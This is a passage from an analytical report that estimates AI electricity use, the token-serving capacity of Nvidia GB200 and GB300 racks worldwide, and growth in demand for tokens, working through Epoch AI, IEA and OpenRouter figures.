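| Chat query with 75,000 words of input | 40 | Servers and cooling |
| Short text from a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.05 | GPUs only |
| Same model with reasoning | 7.6 | GPUs only |
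| Same model as an agent | 1.14 | GPUs only |
| Same model as an agent with reasoning | 50 | GPUs only |

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the energy used by a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot at 0.6 watt-hours. That figure includes a share of the energy spent developing the model, so it doesn't mean that chatbots have become less efficient since 2025.

Energy per token is the energy a query uses divided by the number of tokens in the reply. Epoch AI estimates that a typical ChatGPT query uses 0.3 watt-hours, or 1,080 joules. For a 500-token reply, that is about 2.2 joules per token, including the energy for reading the prompt. Ostrovsky estimates that a response takes roughly 100 trillion operations, which an H100 site at its 8-bit peak could do with about 100 joules. The roughly tenfold gap is plausible because chips draw power even while they wait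 for memory.

Reasoning raises the 70-billion-parameter model's energy use about 150-fold because the model writes long chains of intermediate text before it answers. An agent, a program that lets the model plan, use tools and check its work, calls the model several times for one task. The IEA assumed four to six calls, though some agents make far more, and scaled up the measured energy by the number of tokens. Its agent figures are therefore accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

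The text an agent must read also grows with every step. If each of 20 steps adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads everything so far each time, the text ends up 20,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 210,000. Operators avoid most of this rereading by storing the results of earlier processing. The chips still have to fetch those results from memory for every new token, which keeps the energy use of long tasks high.

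The energy needed for a fixed task has fallen much faster than chip efficiency has risen. The IEA puts the fall at tenfold or more a year, and Google reported a 33-fold reduction for its median prompt in the year to May 2025. Chip efficiency improves by 40% a year, which explains only a small part of this. The IEA also cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Combined with the chip improvements, that would cut energy use fourfold a year. The rest of a tenfold gain would have to come from better serving methods, such as handling many requests at once, or from using smaller models for simple questions.

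### Why total electricity use still rises

Total power grows when the amount of computing grows faster than efficiency:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ growth in efficiency

The world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100 equivalents, tripled in 2025. With efficiency improving 1.4× a year, the power needed to run them grew about 2.1×. Compute grew 2.6× over the year to September 2026, and at that rate power demand would still grow 1.9× a year. Efficiency would have to improve 2.6× a year to keep power demand flat.

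Efficiency gains encourage some of this growth because cheaper answers make AI worth using for more and heavier tasks. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Ordinary chat accounts for little of the total. The IEA calculates that 10 billion queries a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use only about 3.6 TWh a year. One billion agent tasks a day at 50 watt-hours each would use 18 TWh a year for the GPUs alone and, at Epoch AI's ratio of 2.44, about 45 TWh for whole sites.

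Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. It multiplied each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to account for everything else on the site. This is an upper bound because some chips were not yet running and the rest don't always draw full power. If efficiency keeps improving 1.4× a year and the stock grows 2.67×, as projected from sales, the upper bound will reach about 57 GW by the end of 2026.

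The IEA instead estimates actual consumption. AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, about a third of the 485 TWh that all data centres used. The 155 TWh is equivalent to an average power of 17.7 GW. Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW is compatible with this after adjusting for timing. If power doubles during a year, its average is 72% of its final level, or 21.6 GW for a final level of 30 GW. A delay of one quarter between sale and use lowers that to about 18 GW. This leaves almost no allowance for chips drawing less than their rated power, but AI chips also run in data centres that the IEA doesn't class as AI-focused.

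The two sources agree less well on growth. The IEA estimates that electricity use at AI-focused sites rose 50% in 2025, while the chip figures imply that it roughly doubled. Estimates for data centres as a whole also differ widely. S&P Global's figure for 2025 is 788 TWh. Cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out, explains at most about two thirds of the difference from the IEA's figure.

The IEA's central projection is that data centres will use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, including 465 TWh for AI-focused ones. The AI figure implies growth of only 25% a year, partly because the IEA expects shortages of chips and electrical equipment to slow construction.

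### How near the physical limits are

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Rubin uses 5 to 7 × 10^-14 joules for a 4-bit operation, roughly 20 million times as much. Even if each operation erased 1,000 bits, it would use about 20,000 times the minimum energy.

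Ordinary chips can't get close to that limit because their transistors need signals well above thermal noise to switch reliably, and sending signals along wires also takes energy. The practical limits are therefore much closer to current efficiency, but nobody can estimate them as precisely.

Number formats can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to 1, and many models would lose too much accuracy well before 1 bit. Savings outside the GPUs are also limited. Eliminating all the power that a GB200 site uses outside its GPUs, which no real site could do, would raise efficiency 2.44-fold, equal to less than three years of progress at 40% a year. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that the major AI laboratories started in efficient cloud data centres, so they already have the largest savings from better buildings. At a site with a PUE of 1.2, perfect cooling and power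 delivery would save only another 17% of the site's energy.

Reducing the energy used to move data looks more promising, since memory and the links between chips take a growing share of the energy. Stacking memory directly on the processor shortens the distance data travels, but it also concentrates heat, and cooling is already a challenge. According to the IEA, the power of an Nvidia rack rose from 13 kilowatts for the 2020 generation to 130 for Blackwell, and 600 is planned for a later Rubin design. Optical links can also save energy. They are entering production for connections between racks, and the IEA expects them between chips from around 2027 or 2028.

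A reasonable range for forecasts of hardware efficiency over the next few years is growth of 25% to 40% a year. The low end is close to the 16-bit gain since the V100, and the high end is Epoch AI's long-run trend. Over three years, efficiency would rise 1.95-fold at the lower rate and 2.74-fold at the higher one, so the same computing capacity would need about 40% more power at the lower rate than at the higher one.

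## Estimating how many tokens the world's chips can serve

A chip's peak speed doesn't show how much text it can generate, because generating text depends on memory as well as arithmetic. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second the world's newest Nvidia chips could serve, and published enough of its working for readers to repeat the calculation. Its estimates range from 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second, depending mostly on how much text the model reads for each request.

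### The model, the rack and the request

Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla made the estimate, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). They used an open model because the inner dimensions of closed models are secret, and chose Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on Epoch AI's capability index. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token.

The machine is a GB200 rack of 72 GPUs. It does 720 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits and 360 at 8 bits, and its memory delivers 576 terabytes a second.

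The standard request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many models, average about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, and Emberson and Sevilla rounded up to match a common test. They also tried inputs of 25,000 tokens, typical for a coding agent, and 128,000, for long agent sessions. Each user must get at least 35 tokens a second, close to the speed of several commercial services.

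For each stage of a request, prefill (reading) and decode (writing), the method works out how long the arithmetic takes and how long it takes to move the data between memory and the processors, and keeps the longer time:

stage time = the larger of computing time and data-moving time

The total time is less than the sum of the two times because a chip can process one layer of the model while loading the parameters of the next.

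### Prefill

An operator serves many users together in a batch. Call the number of users in it B. In prefill, each input token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, or 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP, so for one user's 8,000 tokens the rack needs

8,000 × 6.4 × 10^10 ÷ (7.2 × 10^17) = 0.71 milliseconds (ms)

Attention, which runs at 8 bits, adds about 0.3 ms. Prefill therefore takes about 1 ms of computing per user, or B ms for a batch of B users.

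The rack also has to read all trillion parameters from memory, not just the active ones, because the tokens in a large batch use different blocks of the model. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, so reading them takes 500 gigabytes ÷ 576 terabytes a second, or 0.87 ms, however many users there are. The chips then write a cache of intermediate results for each input token, which later tokens reuse to avoid repeating the work. The cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 megabytes per user, and writing it adds only 0.0005 ms per user.

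With 100 users, computation takes 100 ms and data movement takes 0.92 ms. Computing speed limits prefill because the chips apply each parameter they fetch to thousands of tokens at once.

### Decode

In decode, the model can't start on a token before it has finished the previous one. Each step produces one token per user, and for that single token the rack reads all 500 gigabytes of parameters again, plus every user's cache. Over 1,000 steps, the parameters take 868 ms. A user's cache holds 8,500 tokens on average while the answer is being written, and reading it 1,000 times takes about 0.5 ms:

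data-moving time in decode = 868 + 0.5B ms

With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 30 to 50 ms and moving the data takes 918 ms, so memory bandwidth, the speed at which memory delivers data, limits decode.

Epoch AI's article gives two values for the arithmetic time, 0.3B ms where it derives the figure and 0.5B ms where it uses it. The smaller one looks right. The parameters account for 0.09 ms per user. Attention took about 0.04 ms per 1,000 tokens in prefill and takes roughly four times as long in decode, because Kimi K2.6 keeps its cache in a compressed form that saves memory but requires extra arithmetic. The total is about 0.25 ms. The article also gives the average cache in decode as 265 mebibytes (278 megabytes), slightly less than the 280 megabytes it gives for a shorter text. At 35 kilobytes per token, the average should be 298 megabytes, but both sizes give a time that rounds to 0.5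 ms.

### Batches and overlapping stages

Prefill leaves the memory nearly idle, and decode does the same to the arithmetic circuits. Operators therefore cut the next batch's prefill into chunks and run them during the current batch's decode, a technique called chunked prefill. Now the total computing runs alongside the total data movement, and a batch takes the longer of the two. With Epoch AI's 0.5 ms for the arithmetic in decode:

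time per batch = the larger of 1.5B ms and 869 + 0.5B ms

The two are equal at 869 users. At that size, running the stages one after the other would take 2.17 seconds, and overlapping them takes 1.30 seconds. Throughput is the number of tokens written divided by this time, or 1,000 × B ÷ time per batch.

| Users in the batch | Time per batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
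|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 935 |
| 870 | 1.31 s | 667,000 | 766 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | 333 |

Up to about 870 users, each extra user slows the others only a little, because they all share the same reading of the parameters. Beyond that, the rack's arithmetic capacity is fully used, so extra users slow down the others without raising total throughput. If decode needs 0.3 ms of computing instead of 0.5 ms, the limit moves to about 1,090 users and 769,000 tokens a second.

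The overlap is less complete in practice than the formula assumes. Chips can process the parameters for prefill and decode tokens together, but each user's attention needs a separate calculation, which Epoch AI's full model accounts for. Some operators instead put prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and send the cache from one to the other. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, found that the strongest GB200 and GB300 setups in one of their tests worked this way.

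### Drafting tokens ahead

Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the rack reads the parameters. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match what it would have generated. If a pass yields three tokens on average, decode reads the parameters and caches only a third as often for the same number of tokens.

Epoch AI puts the gain at about 3× for decode and 1.6× to 2× for a whole request, since drafting does nothing for prefill. The gain also depends on the batch. Dividing the data-moving time by three and ignoring the small cost of rejected drafts, the crossover falls from 869 users to

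1.5B = (869 + 0.5B) ÷ 3, or B ≈ 217

The rack's maximum throughput stays at 667,000 tokens a second because compute still limits it, but the rack reaches that maximum with a quarter of the users, and each user gets an answer about four times as fast. Multiplying the maximum by 3 to account for speculative decoding would therefore overstate the rack's throughput.

With everything included, Epoch AI's article gives the theoretical throughput as 610,000 tokens a second in one place and 640,000 in another, without explaining the difference. Both are below the simple formula's 667,000, perhaps because of the incomplete overlap.

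### Correcting the theory with real tests

Real systems also lose time to delays between chips and inefficient software. To measure the loss, Epoch AI used InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public collection of speed tests. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the tests run on real hardware, and every result links to its recipe and logs. Epoch AI took 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6, on various Nvidia GPUs. For each run it compared the predicted and measured times to the first token and between later tokens, then chose three corrections that made the typical error as small as possible:

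- The chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed.
- They reach 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, a figure that also absorbs time spent sending data between GPUs.
- Every decode step loses a further 5 ms to fixed delays.

These corrections reduce the rack's throughput to about 400,000 tokens a second. Putting them into the simple formula gives nearly the same number. Computing time becomes 1.5B ÷ 0.65, or 2.3B ms, and data-moving time becomes 2,900 + 1.7B ms. The fixed delays add 5,000 ms over 1,000 steps, or about 1,700 ms if drafting cuts the number of steps to a third. At 35 tokens a second, a user's 1,000 tokens may take up to 28,600 ms. That leaves 26,900 ms for computing, enough for about 11,700 users:

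11,700 × 1,000 tokens ÷ 28.6 seconds = 409,000 tokens a second

Their caches fit in the rack's memory, taking up 3.7 of its 13.4 terabytes. The low bandwidth efficiency hardly matters at this size because the operator can add users until computing is the limit again. But it means the crossover of 870 users applies only to ideal hardware. With the corrected figures and no drafting, the crossover is about 4,500 users.

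Small batches fall much further short of their theoretical speed. With 100 users and no drafting, a decode step should take 0.92 ms in theory, but the corrections raise it to about 8 ms, nearly nine times as long. Across all 111 runs, the uncorrected theory overestimated performance by a factor of 5 on average, compared with 1.6 for the full rack.

The figure of 400,000 is therefore an extrapolation. The fastest runs in the data used systems substantially smaller than a 72-GPU rack, and Epoch AI applied the same corrections to every chip type and setup. Erdil's fuller model instead searches over batch sizes and ways of dividing an AI model among chips to find the fastest writing speed at each cost per token. The corrections also go out of date as software improves. Quilici and colleagues report that in August 2026, new versions of one serving program changed within days which of two rival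 chips did more work per dollar.

Epoch AI's only speed requirement is the 35 tokens a second. A service that also promises a short wait for the first token may have to run smaller batches. Quilici and colleagues expect most systems that serve agents to deliver the first token within 0.2 to 5 seconds for nine out of ten requests, but they found that some setups with very high throughput took much longer.

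### From one rack to the world

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 1.9 million GPUs for GB200 racks and 1.5 million for GB300 racks, by Epoch AI's estimate. If every GPU went into a rack of 72, that makes about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks. At 400,000 tokens a second each, the GB200 racks could generate 10.8 billion tokens a second.

The GB300 is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 at 4 bits but no faster at 8 bits, which is the precision used for attention. Only 0.8 ms of the 1.3 to 1.5 ms of computing per user speeds up, so a GB300 rack serves roughly 25% more users. The 21,000 GB300 racks then add 10.5 billion tokens a second, for a total of 21 billion, which is consistent with Epoch AI's rounded figure of 20 billion. Epoch AI's uncorrected total of 36 billion implies a gain of about 50% for the GB300 and is probably somewhat too high.

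The last two columns of the table follow from the ratio of input to output in each kind of request.

| Request (input and output tokens) | Output per second | Input per second | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 160 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 150 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 64 billion | 65 billion |

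Output falls 40-fold between the shortest and longest requests, but the total number of input and output tokens falls less than threefold. Companies usually count both when they announce how many tokens they process, so comparing their figures with the output column alone would make capacity look far too small.

### Why long inputs cost so much

In prefill, the arithmetic for the parameters grows in proportion to the length of the input, but the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of that length, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. An input of 128,000 tokens is 16 times as long as one of 8,000, so the parameters take 16 × 0.71, or 11 ms per user, and attention takes 256 × 0.29, or 74 ms. With another 3 ms for decode, each user needs about 89 ms of computing instead of 1.3 ms.

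At 65% efficiency, a rack that needs 89 ms per user generates 7,300 tokens a second, and all 48,000 racks together generate 350 million. Epoch AI's estimate is 500 million, but rounding can account for the difference. If prefill for the short request takes 0.9 ms instead of 1 ms, attention falls from 0.29 to 0.19 ms and the same calculation gives 490 million. Long-context estimates are much less certain than the short-context one because they multiply small errors in the attention figure by 256.

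Longer inputs also lower the number of users at which computing becomes the limit. Epoch AI puts that number at 130 for inputs of 25,000 tokens, while the figures used here give about 200.

These calculations assume that the model processes the whole input from scratch for each request, but most of an agent's input repeats earlier text, for which the operator can reuse the stored cache. Quilici and colleagues recorded 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at their own firm and replayed the pattern of requests on different chips. In their tests of the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. On one group of eight B300 GPUs, the cache for 91% of the input was already in the chips' high-bandwidth memory.

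Suppose the rack can reuse 95% of a 128,000-token input. For the new tokens, the parameter computation takes 0.6 ms and attention takes about 7 ms, because attention still covers all the earlier tokens. Including decode, computing time per user falls from 89 ms to 11 ms, or 17 ms after correcting for efficiency. Reading the user's 4.5-gigabyte cache 1,000 times takes 26 ms after its own correction, so memory bandwidth is now the limit unless drafting reduces the number of reads. With or without drafting, the rack could serve roughly five to eight times as many long requests as before, and the world figure would rise from 500 million output tokens a second to several billion.

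This also resolves a contradiction in Epoch AI's article. The article describes long requests as limited mainly by memory, which fits agents that reuse their caches. But its formulas show computation becoming the main limit sooner as inputs get longer, which fits a single request processed from scratch.

Reuse only works if the cache is still in memory when the agent sends its next request. The B300 has 50% more high-bandwidth memory than the B200, but in the same tests it had room for nearly twice as much cache, about 43 million tokens compared with 22 million. The model's parameters take up the same space on both, so most of the extra memory is free for caches. The B200 ran about half as many sessions, yet only 73% of its input was in high-bandwidth memory, and it fetched nearly 20% from slower ordinary memory.

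The sessions came from one firm, so other agents may reuse less. Reuse also requires operators to send each request to the machine that holds its cache. In one test of another model, the cache hit rate was 29% instead of a possible 96% because requests landed on the wrong group of chips.

### How fast serving capacity grows

In May, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing speed of the world's AI chips was growing 3.4× a year and their total memory bandwidth 4.1×. The slower of the two limits long-run growth in the number of tokens the world can serve, so Epoch projected that this number would grow 3.4× a year for a fixed model and request length.

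That rate now looks too high for requests that depend on computing. It is close to Emberson's older rate, which includes the buying rush of 2023. If capacity starts at 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, it would reach 68 billion a year later at 3.4× growth, or 52 billion at 2.6×, the latest yearly growth in 8-bit compute.

According to Li, capacity to serve agents has grown 4.6× in a year, faster than compute. That figure combines chip sales with Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also counts memory and the links between chips. At that rate, 500 million tokens a second would grow to 2.3 billion in a year, compared with 1.3 billion at 2.6×.

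Over the year, the world added 1.6 times its starting 8-bit compute and 3.6 times its starting agent capacity. The added chips therefore provided 3.6 ÷ 1.6, or about 2.3 times as much agent capacity per unit of compute as the chips already in use.

Faster memory explains little of this. A GB200 GPU has 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed and 2.4 times its bandwidth, so bandwidth per unit of compute has hardly changed. Larger memory and more chips working as one machine are more likely causes. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes. On a standard server with eight H100s, that is 62.5 of each chip's 80 gigabytes, which leaves 17.5 for caching users' contexts. On a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs, it is 7 of each GPU's 186 gigabytes, which leaves 179, or about ten times as much.

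AgentPerf, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gave a similar result. In June 2026, a GB300 rack supported 57.5 simultaneous agents per GPU and an H200 system supported 1.4 per GPU, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. That is a 41-fold difference between chips whose 8-bit speeds differ by a factor of 2.5. The difference per megawatt is smaller: 24-fold in the same table and up to 20-fold according to NVIDIA. The per-megawatt figures imply about 940 watts per GB300 GPU, which is too little to include the rest of the computing equipment, so they can't be used to estimate how many agents a whole site could support.

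The 4.6× figure is also a poor basis for a long forecast. It covers a single year in which Blackwell racks replaced older servers as the main product, and buyers benefit only once from moving from 8 linked chips to 72. Rubin has 3.5 times the GB300's 8-bit speed but only 2.4 times its memory bandwidth, so as Rubin becomes more common, compute could grow faster than the capacity for bandwidth-dependent work.

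That would be a return to an older pattern, often called the memory wall. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the computing speed of individual chips had doubled every 2.3 years (35% a year) and their memory bandwidth every 4.1 years (18% a year). (The 4.1× a year in the May estimate is for all the world's chips combined, so it mostly reflects growth in their number.) Bandwidth per chip has improved faster lately, by about 55% a year from the H100 to Rubin, but 8-bit speed rose 72% a year over the same period. An H100 can do 590 operations at 8-bit precision in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and a Rubin GPU can do 911. More of the chips' arithmetic capacity will therefore go unused in decode unless operators run larger batches or draft more tokens at a time. Larger batches need more high-bandwidth memory for caches, and that memory is in short supply.

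### Other chips, training and larger models

The 20 billion covers only GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all other chips served as many tokens per unit of compute, the total would be 50 billion. The actual total must be lower because H100s and H200s serve fewer, but Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips could add a good deal.

Some of the racks were also not yet running. Dividing Epoch AI's spending figures for the last quarter of 2025 by its prices gives about 1.2 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs sold that quarter, a third of the total. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, the ones in use could serve about 13 billion tokens a second instead of 20 billion.

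Many of those chips don't serve customers. If every owner used about half of its compute for research and training, as OpenAI did in 2025, the rest could serve about 6.6 billion tokens a second for short requests.

The best closed models probably need more computing per token than Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 scores about as high on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5 did in August 2025, and 8 points below GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. GPT-5.5's price per output token is 7.5 times as high as Kimi K2.6's. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half of its price as gross margin, while Moonshot, Kimi's developer, sells at close to cost. On that guess, GPT-5.5 costs about 3.75 times as much to serve, and the estimate of 6.6 billion tokens a second falls to 1.8 billion.

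Newer open models are larger too. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Quilici and colleagues put in the same range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. At 4 bits per parameter, a GB200 rack takes 2.4 ms to read all the parameters once, instead of 0.87 ms, so an operator needs a larger batch to spread that time over more tokens. The compute needed for prefill depends instead on the number of active parameters, which is secret for the closed models.

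## Measuring the demand for tokens

Companies publish how many tokens their models process, but these totals count only the requests served at the prices and usage limits of the time, not the unmet demand that makes up a shortage. Suppose users would buy 10 billion tokens a second at today's price, but the chips can serve only 6 billion. The total would be 6 billion a second, and it would stay there if operators raised the price until users wanted only that many. If operators added chips instead, the total would rise even though demand had not changed. When capacity is the limit, growth in token use therefore measures growth in supply. Google seems to have been in this position in July 2026, when its chief executive called the company "supply constrained" in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026).

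Token counts can also overstate demand, because some operators charge less than their costs and some employers reward heavy use. Analysts therefore have to compare several proxies, each with different gaps.

### Google, the world and OpenRouter

Google's models process over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its consumer and developer products, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That is about 1.2 billion tokens a second, the figure Epoch AI used in May 2026. This count very likely includes both input and output tokens. If the models processed 8 input tokens for each output token, they would generate about 130 million tokens a second.

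Epoch AI put the growth of Google's monthly token total at around 10× a year, but the published figures imply growth of 6.7× in the year after May 2025, when Google reported 480 trillion tokens. The total had grown about 50× in the year before. The investor Tunguz noticed a slowdown in late 2025, when the total was rising by 107 trillion tokens each month, compared with 250 trillion in early summer. The monthly increase recovered to an average of about 270 trillion between October 2025 and May 2026, but the total still grew only 2.5× in those seven months, or 4.7× a year.

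Google's newer figures count only the tokens that developers and companies use through its application programming interfaces (APIs), which let their software call a model directly. Those tokens made up about a fifth of Google's total in spring 2026. API traffic grew 4.6×, from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a minute (about 530 million a second) a year later, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

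Epoch AI used the research firm Exponential View's estimate of the world total, 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or 5 billion a second. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* cites a later Exponential View report that puts the total at over 30 quadrillion a month in mid-2026, or 11 billion a second, 14 times as much as a year earlier. The two figures are compatible if the older one describes the first quarter of 2026, because at 14× a year the total would more than double in the four months from mid-February to mid-June. A world total is not affected by customers switching between companies, but it adds together tokens from very large and very small models.

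OpenRouter has the most recent and detailed data. Its weekly volume grew 46-fold, from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports a smaller, 29-fold increase, from 7.18 trillion in a week in late November 2025 to 210 trillion in the matching week of 2026.

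| Proxy | Latest figure (tokens per second, input and output) | Date | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | 1.2 billion | May 2026 | 6.7× |
| Google, APIs only | 530 million | third quarter of 2026 | 4.6× |
| World, Exponential View | over 11 billion | mid-2026 | 14× |
| OpenRouter | 410 million | late November 2026 | 46× |

OpenRouter's growth is a poor guide to the whole market. Its data leave out consumer apps and everything customers buy directly from model developers. In late 2025 it handled a little over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API alone handled 8.6 trillion, according to the venture capital firm a16z. Part of its growth since then may come from customers who used to buy elsewhere. Its customers also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, unusually often. These models processed 78% of its tokens in late November 2026. Among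 businesses whose spending the payments company Ramp tracks, only 3.6% use open-source or Chinese models at all, according to Fortune (2026).

Epoch AI's figure of about 10× a year is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for growth in tokens worldwide, with a range of roughly 5× to 14×. Google reported its lower rates directly, but they cover only one company, which was short of chips.

### Extending one engineer's use to the profession

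Another approach is to estimate how many tokens the world would need if everyone in a profession used AI as much as its heaviest users do. Epoch AI did this for software engineers, who already account for much of AI spending. SemiAnalysis attributes over 70% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's recurring revenue to coding.

There were about 30 million software engineers in 2025, and 47% of developers in a Stack Overflow survey that year used AI every day. That makes about 14.1 million daily users.

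The low estimate uses Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Epoch AI assumed 25 input tokens for every output token, so one token in 26 was output:

60 trillion ÷ 26 ÷ 85,000 employees ÷ 30 days = 0.9 million output tokens per employee per day

Multiplying the daily output tokens per engineer by 14.1 million engineers and dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives about 150 million output tokens a second. Epoch AI rounds the daily figure per engineer up to 1 million and the result to 200 million.

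The high estimate is based on reports that Apple lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Assuming the same ratio, and that 80% of the input is billed at the lower price for cached text, $300 buys 5 million output tokens a day from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from the much cheaper Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI uses the Kimi figure to get its upper limit of 4 billion output tokens a second.

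Uber lets each engineer spend up to $1,500 a month on AI, or $50 a day. This puts it in the top tenth, by AI spending per employee, of the 70,000 US businesses that Ramp tracks.

| Use per engineer | Output tokens per day | 14.1 million engineers (output tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's limit, Opus 4.7 prices | 0.8 million | 140 million |
| Meta's average | 0.9 million | 150 million |
| Uber's limit, Kimi K2.6 prices | 4.2 million | 680 million |
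| Apple's limit, Opus 4.7 prices | 5 million | 820 million |
| Apple's limit, Kimi K2.6 prices | 25 million | 4.1 billion |

The top of the range is implausibly high for demand at current prices. Apple's $300 is a maximum, and few engineers are likely to reach it every day. If 14.1 million engineers did, they would spend about $1.1 trillion over 250 working days, roughly six times the annualized revenue from all generative AI in mid-2026. A range of 100 to 800 million output tokens a second fits the evidence better.

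Meta's figure has errors in both directions. It averages over all employees, many of whom don't write software. If engineers were a third of the staff and used all the tokens, the low estimate would triple. But Meta encouraged heavy use, and few companies are likely to match it soon. Estimates of the number of engineers also range from 20 to 50 million, and the 47% is from mid-2025. The method leaves out every other profession. According to the technology site The Decoder, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each account for only a few per cent of agent use, so these fields could add a lot of demand later.

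The ratio of input to output matters most when comparing demand with capacity. Epoch AI concluded that the newest Nvidia chips would struggle to serve this demand if each request had 128,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, because they could then generate only about 500 million output tokens a second. But the demand figures assume inputs of 25,000 tokens. With 128 input tokens for each output token, Meta's 60 trillion tokens include much less output, and the low estimate falls to 30 million output tokens a second, well within that capacity. The same ratio lowers Apple's limit at Opus prices to about 240 million. Only the most extreme case, Apple's limit at Kimi prices, still exceeds capacity, at about 1.1 billion.

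Counting input and output tokens together avoids assuming a ratio between them. Meta's employees used 23.5 million tokens each per day, so 14.1 million engineers at that rate would use 3.8 billion tokens a second, about a third of the world total in mid-2026.

### Why use is growing

New users account for only part of the growth, and the rest comes from more tokens per user. The Gemini app's monthly users rose 54% in the year to October 2026, though Pichai said in July that its daily users had tripled in a year.

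Reasoning accounts for part of the growth in token counts, because operators count the model's intermediate text even if the user never sees it. Exponential View estimates that total tokens grew 39-fold between January 2025 and April 2026, while the output that users received grew 30-fold.

Agents have a larger effect because they reread earlier text at every step. According to Exponential View, a coding task takes about 3,400 tokens in a multi-turn chat and 4.2 million with an agent.

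OpenRouter classifies its customers' accounts by behavior, such as how often they call tools and how quickly one request follows another. Accounts that behave like agents sent 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. Applied to the weekly totals, these shares imply that agents' use rose from 1 trillion to 198 trillion tokens a week, while other use rose from 4.4 trillion to about 52 trillion. Agents account for about 80% of the growth, but other use still grew 12-fold.

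Token totals overstate the cost of processing agents' requests. In October, the average agent request on OpenRouter had 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as the average human request, and 99% of agents' tokens were input. Much of that input was cached, and a cached token costs about an eighth as much as a new input token. In November, agents' tokens cost $0.12 per million and human users' tokens cost $0.41, so an agent's request cost about seven times as much as a human's. Part of the price difference may come from agents using cheaper models, which also need less computing.

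Agents also give users a reason to buy more tokens for the same task. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured which tasks agents solved as their token budgets increased. About 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tests by about 25%. For the best models, a 20-fold increase, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, raised the length of cybersecurity tasks they could complete 80% of the time about sevenfold, from about 2 hours of skilled human work to 14 hours.

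AISI also compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for each task with the time a skilled person would take:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^0.7 to 1.0

A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. In AISI's own examples, token use rises much faster, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. Under the fitted relationship, the one-hour task would need only 60 times as many tokens as the one-minute task, even with an exponent of 1. The fitted relationship is safer to use, though individual tasks vary widely around it.

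Newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones do, so each release can make more tokens worth buying. But newer models also solve some tasks with fewer tokens, and extra tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where agents can check their own work, such as programming.

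### Falling prices

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose a company spends $1,300 a month on a task that only a large model can do. A year later, a small model can do it equally well for $100 a month. If the company only needs the same amount of work, it stops using the large model and its spending falls by 92%. If the lower cost makes other work worth automating, it may spend the full $1,300 again and get 13 times as much done. It may also spend part of the savings on a large model for harder tasks.

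The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If the elasticity is constant:

change in spending = (old price ÷ new price)^(elasticity − 1)

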